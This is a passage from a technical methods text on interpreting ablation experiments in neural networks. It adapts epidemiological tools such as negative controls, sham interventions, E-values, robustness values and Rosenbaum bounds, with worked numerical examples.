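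These results are reassuring about word frequency in copying tasks, but other features can change conclusions about a component. In the indirect-object experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the choice of corrupted prompts determined whether induction heads appeared to matter. Ordinary patching ranked one induction head second among all 144 heads when the corrupted prompts had three different names, but none of the circuit's four induction heads reached the top 26 when the two names were only swapped. Swapping the names leaves one of them repeated, so the heads that detect repetition receive much the same information from both prompts.

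A feature shared by every prompt in a set usually makes a claim look more general than it is, because the result has been shown only for text with that feature. Within that set, the feature is not a confounder, because it doesn't vary, or a collateral effect, because the ablation doesn't cause it. It can become a strict confounder when a researcher compares two tasks. For example, if all the copying prompts use common words and all the addition prompts use rare symbols, a difference in ablation effects may come from frequency rather than the task. The researcher should record the feature for every prompt, build sets in which it varies while the task stays the same, and test the same components on each set.

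### What to measure for each candidate

| Candidate | Usual bias in the functional claim | Confounder or collateral effect | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations unlike any met in training | Overstates the component's role, but can understate it | Collateral effect; a confounder between heads if their typical doses differ | The dose on each prompt, calculated from normal activations |
| Rescaling by later normalisation | Understates the role when the right word is already ahead | Collateral effect; a confounder between heads if their alignment with the stream differs | The normalisation factor in both runs, and the ablation effect with the factor fixed |
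| Other components that compensate | Understates the role | Collateral effect; any coupling already present may be a confounder between heads | Direct effects of later components with and without the ablation, preferably at several doses |
| Dependence on the state of other components | Either direction | Neither; it is part of the intervention effect | The outcome for all four combinations of normal and corrupted activations |
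| Other functions of the same component | Overstates the role in the named function | Collateral effect; a confounder between heads | The loss from ablation on tasks that don't need the function |
| Relays | Credits the component with work done elsewhere | Collateral effect; a confounder between heads | The effect through each later component separately |
| Dormant pathways | Overstates the role of a direction | Collateral effect | The effects of the direction's parts, and how much each part varies normally |
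| Features shared by all the test prompts | Overstates how general the claim is | Neither within one set of prompts; a confounder between tasks | The effect on prompt sets in which the feature varies |

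## Testing for hidden confounders with negative controls

The measurements in the table above require a researcher to already have a particular confounder in mind. A negative control can reveal a bias that nobody has thought of. The researcher repeats the analysis on a case where the claimed function should produce no effect but a hidden bias would probably still operate. If an effect appears, something other than the claimed function produced it and may have contributed to the main result too.

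In *Negative Controls*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) recommended that epidemiologists adopt negative controls from laboratory biology. Suppose elderly people who had a flu vaccine die less often than those who did not. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more willing to travel to a clinic. A flu vaccine doesn't prevent broken bones, so if vaccinated people also break fewer bones, the two groups probably differed in health from the start. According to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, political scientists and economists usually call similar checks placebo tests.

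The supposed cause has no effect on a good negative control, but the hidden bias affects it in the same way it affects the main outcome. In a study of whether a vaccine prevents deaths, fractures qualify if frail people are more likely both to die and to break bones. The vaccine has no effect on baldness either, but frailty may not affect it, so equal rates of baldness in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups would not show that the groups were equally healthy. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state the source of the suspected bias and its expected direction in advance. It also distinguishes detecting a bias from correcting for it. Correction is harder because the researcher needs to know how large the bias is in the main analysis.

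The same reasoning works for ablations, although the hidden bias often comes from a side effect of the ablation rather than a common cause. A control for general disruption has to disrupt the network in much the same way as the original ablation.

### An outcome that the function should not affect

Huang used only one control of this kind, the addition task. Quirke (2026) used several in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. He zeroed attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much log-probability fell on six families of prompts, covering arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates, clock times and facts. He scored each head by its damage to the target family minus its greatest damage to any other family. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five heads chosen for clock-time arithmetic lowered log-probability by 1.875 nats on clock times and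 by at most 0.486 nats on any other family.

Subtracting the greatest damage is strict, since one badly affected control family is enough to give a head a low score. But Quirke also used this score to choose the heads, so the low damage on the control families is partly a result of the selection. A fairer test would use control tasks that weren't used to choose the heads.

Subtracting the control effect is a form of correction, and it assumes that the bias is equally large in both tasks. Suppose that ablating a head costs 0.30 nats on a copying task and 0.12 nats on a control task that needs no copying. All of the 0.12 is then bias. If the bias on the copying task is r times as large,

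effect of losing the function = 0.30 − r × 0.12

| Bias on the copying task, compared with the control task | Bias (nats) | Effect left for copying (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Equal | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Twice as large | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Two and a half times as large | 0.30 | 0 |

The two ablation effects show that some bias exists, because the 0.12 should have been zero. They don't determine r, so the corrected effect could be 0.24 or 0.06.

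The correction also fails if the control task needs the function. If 0.05 of the 0.12 nats came from lost copying, the bias on the control task would be only 0.07. If the copying task had the same bias, the effect on it would be 0.23, and subtracting the full 0.12 would remove part of that effect.

The researcher can bring r closer to 1 by choosing a control that resembles the target task in its text, length and starting probability. The copying prompts themselves contain one possible control. In "river stone lamp coat. river stone lamp", the model also has to predict the full stop after the first "coat", with no earlier full stop to copy. An ablation that disrupts the model in general should harm this prediction too, though perhaps not by the same amount.

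Several control tasks are better than one because they show how much the bias varies. Schuemie and colleagues prefer to estimate bias from many cases with no true effect for the same reason. If three control tasks lost 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20 nats, subtracting these from the 0.30 nats lost on copying would leave between 0.10 and 0.25 nats. This range is only a guide, because the bias on copying could be smaller or larger than on any of the control tasks.

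### Sham interventions

In a sham operation, a surgeon makes the incision but leaves out the treatment. The equivalent in a network is to alter the same component at the same tokens but leave out the element claimed to be important.

The simplest sham intervention, which Quirke included, replaces an activation with its own value from the same prompt. This should have almost no effect, so a large effect would point to faulty code. But because the sham leaves the activation unchanged, it can't reveal damage caused by the mere act of changing it.

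Activations from other prompts make a more demanding sham. Quirke took the most important clock-time head and moved its activation from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209 nats, which seemed to show that the head carries an instruction to add. But it rose by 1.338 nats when the activation came from a prompt for the same computation as the target. Although the clock-time heads had done well on the control families, the 1.209-nat rise is therefore not evidence for this more specific claim about one of them. The sham result does not undermine the ablation effect of 1.875 nats.

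A researcher could build a similar sham for the copying head. On "green chair table coat. green chair table", a head that copies should also push the prediction towards "coat", so moving its output from this prompt into the original one should do little damage. If it does as much damage as an output from a prompt where the head should copy a different word, the loss of the copied word doesn't explain the damage.

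*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether a language model explaining its own answer reuses the information that led to that answer. The study designed sham controls to lack only the variable under study. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though their explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

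One test moved activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This shifted the start of the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Activations from a run where the expert had endorsed a different option shifted it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert had endorsed.

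Another test removed a direction in activation space that encoded which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, this shifted the explanation by 0.0028 on the same scale (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). The effect is tiny, but it was reliably larger than that of removing random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for the expert's choice and fitted a new direction the same way. Removing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The study required the upper confidence limit for that share to be below 50%, so the claim failed.

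The random directions missed the problem because they shared the geometry of the activations but not the fitting procedure, while the direction from scrambled labels shared both. This control was still imperfect, because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats it as a stress test, not as a way to isolate the expert's choice.

A negative control must also change the activation by about as much as the real intervention does. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activation along the fitted direction with its value under a different cue. The effect, 0.00047, met every criterion set in advance. But the real replacement changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled-label control and about twelve times as much as the random one. A smaller change will usually have a smaller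 effect whatever the direction means, so meeting the criteria is weak evidence that the direction has a specific role.

Shams can also identify cases where an intervention is too disruptive to interpret. In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) tried to tell when a reasoning model that has already stated an answer can stop. They briefly zeroed 256 selected values in the late MLP blocks of Qwen3-8B and measured the stop margin, which is the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit of any other token. They also zeroed two random sets with the same number of values in each layer. If the margin is h_B normally, h_T with the selected values zeroed, and h_R1 and h_R2 with the random sets zeroed, then

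c = h_T − max(h_R1, h_R2)

d = max(|h_R1 − h_B|, |h_R2 − h_B|)

c measures how much more the selected values matter than the random ones, and d measures how easily any disturbance moves the margin. On maths problems where the model would otherwise continue, the method accepts the answer only if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75. A version for multiple-choice questions requires c of at least 0 and d of at most 0.4375, along with other checks.

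Suppose the normal margin is −8, zeroing the selected values raises it to 0, and zeroing the two random sets gives −7.8 and −6.5. Then c is 6.5, which passes, but d is 1.5, which fails, so the method rejects the case even though the selected values had a far larger effect than either random set. Unlike subtraction, this rule doesn't assume that the bias is equal for the selected and random values.

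An ablation study could apply the same rule by setting aside prompts on which random ablations change the output. This is safer than discarding prompts that the candidate's own ablation disrupted, because the choice of prompts doesn't depend on the candidate's effect. The conclusion would cover only the remaining, more stable prompts. The study would need more than two random sets, since a fragile prompt could pass both by chance.

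### Repeating the analysis on a randomised network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis common at the time, which did not correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The paper proposes an equivalent check for interpretability methods, in which the researcher many times gives the network random weights and applies the whole method to it. The p-value is calculated as in Huang's comparison, with random networks in place of random sets of heads.

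The paper tests this idea on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Each experiment used 100 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value was about 0.01.

| What the probe read | Network | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT, with all weights randomised in the controls | Every layer did better, with large effects | No layer was distinguishable |
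| Parts of speech | BERT, with all weights randomised in the controls | Large effects | Only the middle layers did better, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M, with word embeddings kept in the controls | About 100 standard deviations better at the embeddings | About 25 standard deviations better in the final layers |

These results don't show that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words, and some survives a pass through random layers. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Comparing a network with a random one shows what training added, whereas comparing it with guessing also measures what the input already contains.

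A completely random network is less useful as a control for ablation. It can't copy words, so ablation has no copying to damage, and the effect will be near zero even if the method's interpretation is wrong. It also lacks the biases that training creates, such as any tendency of later layers to rely more on the labelled heads, so the control would not detect them. It is still useful for detecting a search procedure that reports an impressive set of heads in any network.

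The paper also suggests milder controls, including networks with only some blocks randomised and checkpoints saved partway through training. To test a claim about copying, a researcher could look for a checkpoint that handles ordinary text but can't yet copy, and ablate the heads in the same positions. If this damages ordinary predictions as much as it does in the finished model, much of the damage in the finished model may have nothing to do with copying. This control shares more of the biases that training creates, although a head's role may change before training ends.

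### False comfort and false alarms

A negative control can look clean because opposing biases cancel. Suppose an unfamiliar activation worsens performance on the control task by 0.12 nats, but later components compensate fully, so the control shows no effect. If the activation does the same damage on the copying task and later components make up only 0.02 nats, 0.10 nats of bias remain there. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns of opposing biases like these. A control can also look clean because it can't register damage, as with accuracy on a task the model always fails.

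The opposite mistake is to treat every effect in a control as evidence against the claim. If a researcher writes the addition problems as "12 + 5 = 17. 12 + 5 =", the model can answer by copying, so removing a real copying head should make its answers worse. An effect can also come from a bias that the main test doesn't share. For instance, zero may be much further from a head's normal activation on numerals than on words. The paper on caveats describes the same problem in epidemiology, where measurement error or missing data can produce a false association in the control even when the main result isn't confounded.

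Even a method that rejects every negative control may accept false claims. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features. The researchers associated a feature with a next word if that word was more than four times as common where the feature was active as overall. None of the 16 artificial features, which included random directions and scrambled features, passed this test.

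The researchers then removed 405 of the most strongly associated real features and checked whether this hurt predictions of the associated word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but a different associated word. The association test was therefore informative, but passing it did not establish that a feature specifically affected its word.

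Some of the remaining 55% may have had effects that the ablation test missed. To check this, the researchers ran positive controls, removing directions that should influence the word. In the two setups based on Pythia-160M, the ablation test detected 90% of these directions, so the low figure for real features there (40%) is probably not mainly due to missed effects. In the two setups based on the larger Pythia-410M, removing the directions often had the wrong relative effect, so a feature that failed the ablation test there may still have the proposed function.

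## Calculating how strong a hidden confounder would have to be

A sensitivity analysis calculates how much hidden bias it would take to overturn a causal claim. A negative control can detect hidden bias, but when it detects none, it doesn't provide that amount. The method of sensitivity analysis goes back to the dispute over smoking in the 1950s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Nobody had measured such a trait, so researchers couldn't adjust for it.

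Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues argued in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009) that the excess risk among smokers was too large for a hidden confounder to explain. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) retell the argument in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking were harmless and a hidden trait produced the whole difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found one so strongly linked to smoking.

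The arithmetic is short. Let p₁ be the share of smokers with the trait, p₀ the share of non-smokers with it, and g the factor by which it multiplies the risk of cancer. If smoking has no effect, the observed risk ratio is

RR = (1 + p₁(g − 1)) / (1 + p₀(g − 1))

Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the trait. If the trait multiplies the risk of cancer by 10, smokers have 9.1/1.9 = 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers. If it multiplies the risk by 100, the ratio is 8.3. The ratio stays below p₁/p₀ = 9 however large g becomes. It can't exceed g either, so the trait needs a strong link to both smoking and cancer to produce a large ratio.

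There appears to be no published sensitivity analysis of a claim about a network component. The calculations for heads below therefore apply established formulas to an invented study, as a proposal for how researchers could use them. A researcher takes a model with 144 heads and labels the 24 that attend most strongly in the induction pattern, without looking at their ablation effects. The researcher then ablates each head in turn and counts the ablation as harmful if it lowers the log-probability of the right word by more than a cut-off fixed in advance. It is harmful for 12 of the 24 labelled heads and 15 of the 120 others, so

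RR = (12/24) / (15/120) = 0.5 / 0.125 = 4

### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value, which condenses this kind of argument into one number. They describe a hidden confounder by two risk ratios. One, here called a, is how many times as common the hidden property is among labelled heads as among the others. The other, g, is how many times it multiplies the risk that ablation is harmful. The confounder can then inflate the observed risk ratio by at most the bounding factor

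B = a × g / (a + g − 1)

For a property that a head either has or lacks, the bound follows from the smoking formula. For fixed a and g, the bias is greatest when every labelled head has the property, so p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/a. Substituting gives g / (1 + (g − 1)/a), which simplifies to B. VanderWeele and Ding note that the bound also holds for properties with many levels and for several confounders together.

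The E-value is the strength at which a confounder with equal ratios could just account for the whole result. Setting a = g = E and B = RR gives

RR = E² / (2E − 1)

E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the heads, E = 4 + √12 ≈ 7.46. To explain the result away, a hidden property would have to be about 7.5 times as common among labelled heads as among unlabelled ones and multiply the risk of harm by about 7.5, even after the researcher's existing adjustments.

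An example with whole numbers of heads comes very close to this case. Suppose all 24 labelled heads and 16 of the others have the hidden property. Suppose also that ablation is harmful for half of the heads with the property, whether labelled or not, and for 7 of the 104 heads without it. There are then 12 harmful ablations among the labelled heads and 8 + 7 = 15 among the others, which matches the records exactly even though the label has no effect.

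If one of the ratios is smaller than 7.46, the other has to be larger:

| How many times as common among labelled heads | How many times it must multiply the risk of harm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7.46 | 7.46 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 16 | 5 |

Both ratios must be greater than 4, which is Cornfield's condition again. A property that a quarter or more of the other heads have therefore can't explain the whole result on its own, because it can be at most four times as common among the labelled heads.

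The researcher should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. The standard error of the logarithm of RR is √(1/12 − 1/24 + 1/15 − 1/120) = 0.316, which gives a 95% interval of 2.15 to 7.43. The E-value for 2.15 is 3.7, so a confounder with both ratios equal to 3.7 could make the result compatible with no effect. For the stronger claim that removing a labelled head is at least twice as likely to be harmful, the researcher divides 4 by 2 before applying the formula and gets an E-value of 3.4.

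A confounder that reaches the E-value could remove the effect, but won't necessarily. If only a quarter of the labelled heads had a property with both ratios at 7.46, that property would produce a risk ratio of 2.15, too small to account for the full 4.

VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants fed only breast milk (95% interval 1.8 to 8.7). The study did not measure whether the mothers smoked. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by 4 and were twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, B would be 8/5 = 1.6. Dividing the estimate and its interval by 1.6 gives a risk ratio of at least 2.4 (1.1 to 5.4). The E-values are 7.26 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower limit.

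Their other examples show how an E-value differs from a p-value. Breastfeeding had a risk ratio of 0.80 for childhood leukaemia, with p < 0.001, but the E-value was only 1.8 (for ratios below 1, the researcher first takes the inverse). For ovarian cancer in the mother, the risk ratio was 0.5 and the p-value was higher, at 0.006, but the E-value was 3.4. The evidence of an association was therefore stronger for leukaemia, even though it would take a stronger hidden confounder to explain the ovarian cancer result.

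E-values depend on how the researcher codes the outcome. In the invented study, ablation is harmless for 87.5% of the other heads and 50% of the labelled ones. Coding the outcome as harmlessness gives a risk ratio of 1.75 and an E-value of 2.9, while coding it as harm gives an E-value of 7.46 from the same data. Both are correct, because multiplying the risk of harm by some factor is different from dividing the chance of harmlessness by that factor. A researcher who tried both codings and reported only the larger E-value would mislead readers.

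### The robustness value

Sorting ablations into harmful and harmless also discards the sizes of their effects, which a regression keeps. Suppose the researcher regresses each head's drop in log-probability on its label, layer and output norm, and finds that the drop is on average 0.30 nats larger for labelled heads than for unlabelled heads at equal layer and norm. With a standard error of 0.075, t = 4. The regression has 140 degrees of freedom, because there are 144 heads and four fitted coefficients (including the constant).

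Cinelli and Hazlett measure a hidden confounder's strength by how much it explains of what the regression leaves unexplained. Let R_D be the share of the remaining variation in the label that the hidden property explains, after layer and norm. Let R_Y be the share of the remaining variation in the drops that it explains, after layer, norm and the label. The size of the bias is then

bias = standard error × √df × √(R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D))

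The estimate is t times the standard error, so the bias cancels it when

R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D) = t² / df

The robustness value is the solution in which the two shares are equal. If we write R for both and f² for t²/df, the condition becomes R² + f²R − f² = 0, and

R = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f² = 16/140 = 0.114 and R = 0.286. A hidden property could reduce the estimate to zero if it explained at least 28.6% of the remaining variation in both the label and the drops, but not if it explained less than 28.6% of both.

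A weaker confounder could make the result non-significant. To calculate how strong it would have to be, the researcher first subtracts from f the value that corresponds to the significance threshold, as Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain in *sensemakr*, a tutorial for the software that calculates these values. At the 5% level, that value is 1.98/√139 = 0.168. This leaves 0.338 − 0.168 = 0.170, and the same formula then gives 0.156. A confounder that explained about 16% of both would therefore be enough.

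The tutorial also recommends reporting the extreme case in which the hidden property explains all the remaining variation in the drops. The property would then need to explain only t²/(t² + df) = 16/156, or 10.3%, of the remaining variation in the label. This is a useful check on the robustness value because 28.6% is not a separate minimum for each share. A property that explains more of the variation in the drops needs to explain less of the variation in the label.

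The method makes no assumption about the hidden confounder's distribution, and it covers several confounders acting together, even non-linearly. It still relies on the regression, so if the label's effect differs greatly between early and late layers, the 0.30 nats is an incomplete summary of that effect, even if its robustness value is high.

### Benchmarking against a measured covariate

The figure of 28.6% is hard to judge without a comparison. Benchmarking provides one by expressing the hidden confounder's strength as a multiple of a measured confounder's. In their study of Darfur, Cinelli and Hazlett propose gender as the benchmark. The attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers but singled out women for sexual violence, so arguably no hidden trait was as closely linked as gender to who was harmed.

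For the heads, output norm could be the benchmark. Suppose norm explains d = 10% of the variation in the label that layer leaves unexplained, and y = 11% of the variation in the drops that layer and the label leave unexplained. For a hidden property k times as strong as norm in both respects, Cinelli and Hazlett's bounds are

R_D = k × d / (1 − d)

R_Y ≤ η² × y / (1 − y)

where η = (√k + r) / √(1 − r²) and r² = k × d² / ((1 − kd)(1 − d)). With k = 1, η² is 1.25. Putting the results into the bias formula gives:

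| Hidden property compared with norm | Share of label explained | Greatest share of drops explained | Greatest bias (nats) | Estimate left (nats) | t-value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 11.1% | 15.4% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| Twice as strong | 22.2% | 31.8% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Three times as strong | 33.3% | 49.4% | 0.44 | −0.14 | −2.1 |

The claim would still hold if a hidden confounder were as strong as output norm, but one twice as strong would account for almost all of the estimated effect. A critic therefore needs to argue only that an unmeasured property, such as how heavily later layers rely on the head, matters about twice as much as output norm.

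A simpler method is to put norm's own 10% and 11% into the bias formula, which gives a bias of 0.10 nats instead of 0.12. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that this shortcut can mislead, because comparing heads with the same label creates a link between norm and the hidden property even if the two were originally unrelated. If both make a head more likely to get the label, a labelled head with a small norm probably has a lot of the hidden property. Norm's measured link to the drops is then partly due to the hidden property, and η allows for this.

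The corrected bounds from formal benchmarking require the hidden confounder to be orthogonal to the measured covariates, meaning that it has no linear relationship with them (*Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias*, 2023). If later layers' reliance on a head partly depends on the head's norm, the comparison covers only the part of that reliance that norm and layer don't predict.

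### Rosenbaum's bound for matched pairs

A researcher who matches heads instead of fitting a regression can use a bound from Rosenbaum. Suppose the researcher pairs each of ten labelled heads with an unlabelled head from the same layer and of similar norm, and that in all ten pairs, ablating the labelled head does more damage. If the label has no effect and each head in a pair was equally likely to get it, the chance of this result is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001.

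A hidden property could make the two heads unequally likely to get the label. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) describes Rosenbaum's approach as a limit on an odds ratio. Two heads with the same measured properties may differ in their odds of getting the label by at most a factor Γ (gamma). If their odds differ by exactly a factor of Γ and exactly one of them has the label, the head with the higher odds has it with probability Γ/(1 + Γ).

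In the worst case, the favoured head is always the one whose ablation does more damage. The chance that all ten pairs favour the labelled head is then (Γ/(1 + Γ))¹⁰:

| Γ | Greatest chance in one pair | Greatest p-value for ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.017 |
| 2.86 | 0.74 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.056 |

The result stays significant at the 5% level up to a Γ of about 2.9 in a one-sided test and about 2.2 in a two-sided test. A hidden property that tripled a head's odds of getting the label could therefore explain the result, but only if it also predicted almost perfectly which ablation does more damage. This second condition is hard to meet, so Γ tends to understate how robust the result is.

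With only ten pairs, a single pair can also change the bound a lot. If nine of the ten favour the labelled head, the one-sided limit falls to about 1.5. More pairs can raise the limit, but if 80% of pairs favour the labelled head, it can't exceed 0.8/0.2 = 4, however many pairs there are.

Γ here is the strength of confounding at which the result stops being significant, so it corresponds to the E-value of 3.7 for the confidence limit and the robustness value of 0.156. The three numbers can't be compared directly because they are on different scales.

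### The threshold for collateral effects

All three measures describe a common cause that exists before anyone ablates a head, so they do not suit collateral effects, which the ablation itself produces. Suppose a model gets 10% of copying prompts wrong normally and 40% wrong when a researcher ablates one head. The risk ratio is 4, and the formula gives an E-value of 7.46. But if a disturbance occurs in every ablated run and no normal run, then a, the ratio of its frequency in ablated runs to its frequency in normal runs, is infinite. As a grows without limit, the bounding factor approaches g, the factor by which the disturbance multiplies errors, so a g of only 4 would account for the whole increase. Reporting 7.46 would make the claim look much more robust than it is.

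For collateral effects, a plain sum is enough:

measured effect = loss of the named function + total of collateral effects

If ablating a head raises the loss by 0.30 nats, collateral effects must total at least 0.30 nats to explain the whole increase without the head's function. A claim that the function accounts for at least half of the increase holds only if collateral effects total no more than 0.15 nats. The total must include collateral effects that lower the loss as well as those that raise it. For example, if other components compensate for the ablation and lower the loss by 0.10 nats, the disturbances must raise it by at least 0.40 nats to explain the whole increase.

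McClean and colleagues describe a similar limit for confounding, which directly bounds the difference between the estimate and the true effect. It is flexible, but they point out that it is hard to interpret on its own. Dividing it by a measured collateral effect is one way to make it meaningful. For Huang's five heads, if the loss on addition is purely collateral, a collateral effect only 1.5 times as large would explain the whole loss on copying. An effect 1.3 times as large would explain the lower end of Huang's confidence interval. General disruption could easily differ by that much between two such different tasks.

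### Prompts and heads as units of analysis

The measures are meaningful only if the researcher counts the right things as observations. Suppose a study ablates one labelled head and one control head on a thousand prompts each. Ablating the labelled head raises the loss by 0.30 nats more on average than ablating the control head, and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across prompts. Treating the 2,000 measurements as independent observations gives t = 13.4 and a robustness value of 0.26, almost as high as in the study of 144 heads.

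That robustness value is useless for a claim about copying heads. The study has only two heads, so any property in which they differ, such as layer or norm, explains 100% of the variation in the label. R_D is then 1, the bias formula divides by zero, and the bias has no upper limit. Adding more prompts would not fix this, because there would still be only two heads. The study does give precise evidence that, on prompts of this kind, removing this labelled head does more damage than removing this control head.

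To compare types of head, the researcher should average each head's effect over the prompts and treat each head as one observation. With 144 heads and a thousand prompts, there are 144,000 measurements but only 144 observations. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* deals with a similar problem, in which whole groups of people receive a treatment together. Measurements from the same head form such a group because they share its label.

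Even 144 may be too large a sample size, because heads in one network are not independent. They developed in the same training run, and heads in the same layer read the same residual stream. As an extreme case, suppose the 24 labelled heads fill two whole layers of 12, and the ablation effects within a layer have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction for grouped data multiplies the variance by 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The lower confidence limit for the risk ratio then falls from 2.15 to 1.32, and its E-value falls from 3.7 to 2.0. Both would fall less if the labelled heads were spread across layers.

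The *sensemakr* tutorial demonstrates the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups instead of single observations. A researcher could resample layers this way, but 12 layers may be too few to give a reliable interval. Repeating the study in separately trained models would provide more independent evidence.

Heads can also affect one another's results. McClean and colleagues list the standard assumption that one subject's treatment doesn't change another's outcome. Copying heads may violate this assumption, because removing one can do less damage when another is present. The effect of having the label then depends on how many other heads have it, and no calculation about hidden confounders corrects for that.

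### E-values for cues in a prompt

The nearest published use of this calculation concerns features of the input. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They tested whether a model answered correctly more often when a cue pointed to the right answer. The cues were the order of the names, the relative popularity of the items, and how closely each name was associated with words like "longest". They also asked each model for the underlying numbers and recorded whether those numbers implied the right answer.

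These cues tend to occur together. For example, the highest mountain is also famous. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a set of questions in which all 16 combinations of the four factors were equally common. This controls for the measured cues but not for unmeasured ones, so they also calculated E-values.

| Factor | Approximate risk ratio for a correct answer | Reported E-value |
|---|---|---|
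| Order of the names | Almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B | 3.28 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | 1.1 to 1.25 | About 1.1 to 1.6, for popularity and association together |
| Association with words like "longest" | 1.05 to 1.15 | As for popularity |
| The model's own numbers | About 1.5 in the largest models | Above 2 in larger models |

The order of the names has the highest E-value, though it is the factor for which an E-value is least necessary. Lehmann and colleagues gave the model every pair in both orders, so nothing about the rivers could have influenced which name came first. This kind of experiment already removes strict confounding, as ablation does for a single head.

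The researchers couldn't assign popularity, so famous rivers may differ from obscure ones in many unrecorded ways, such as how often the training text compares their lengths. E-values of 1.1 to 1.6 mean fairly weak confounders could explain these small effects.

Lehmann and colleagues interpret the values above 2 for the model's own numbers as "comparatively strong causal robustness", which seems too generous. If one river is ten times as long as the other, a model is more likely both to give numbers in the right order and to choose the right river, even if it doesn't use the numbers to choose. A large gap could easily double the chance of each.

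They also warn against comparing risk ratios between models, and the same warning applies to E-values. If a cue raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is 2.4. If it raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gain is still 20 points, but the risk ratio is 1.33 and the E-value is 2.0. Ablation studies that compare success rates across models would have the same problem.

### Criticisms of E-values

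E-values are easy to calculate, so people can report them without thinking about any particular confounder. The formula uses only the risk ratio, so the E-value contains no information that the risk ratio lacks. VanderWeele and Ding anticipate that editors might demand a minimum value, but refuse to propose one because of the harm done by the 0.05 cut-off for p-values. They also stress that an E-value depends on which covariates the study adjusted for, and that it does not account for measurement error, selection bias or selective reporting.

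Without a cut-off, people can describe the same number very differently. Xiang and colleagues reviewed a study of weight and back pain that reported E-values of 1.32 to 1.92 and called its results moderately robust. When they gave the study's details to language models, Claude judged hidden confounding highly likely to explain the result with the E-value of 1.32, while ChatGPT judged it only possible. Three of the four models calculated all 11 E-values correctly, and their verdicts mostly followed the size of the E-value. Xiang and colleagues count this agreement as a success, but a model could achieve it without judging whether a strong enough confounder exists.

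A threshold doesn't show how likely a confounder is to exceed it. Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, proposes calculating that probability from a prior distribution for the strength of confounding. Costa acknowledges that the data can't separate bias from the true effect, so the calculated probability depends on the prior.

Costa's calculation also uses the wrong threshold. His confounding parameter is the factor by which bias multiplies the risk ratio, so confounding can explain away the result once this factor equals the observed risk ratio. He instead compares it with the E-value, which is larger. For a risk ratio of 4, his moderate prior gives about a 0.6% chance that the bias factor reaches 4, but only about a 0.006% chance that it reaches the E-value of 7.46. His published probabilities therefore understate the chance, under his own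 model, that confounding explains away the results.

VanderWeele and Ding leave readers to judge plausibility, but say as guidance that variables with twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in medicine and social science. That guidance may not apply to attention heads. Removing Huang's five selected heads did about 14 times as much damage as removing random ones, so large multiples may be ordinary in networks. It is therefore risky to call an E-value of 7.46 reassuring by medical standards.

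Comparing the required strength of a hidden confounder with the strength of measured ones is a better guide. Suppose large outputs are three times as common among labelled heads and triple the risk of harm. They can then inflate the risk ratio by at most 9/5 = 1.8. For a hidden property to explain a risk ratio of 4, both ratios would need to be 7.46. This comparison helps only if the researcher has measured properties that matter, because any threshold would look high next to irrelevant ones.

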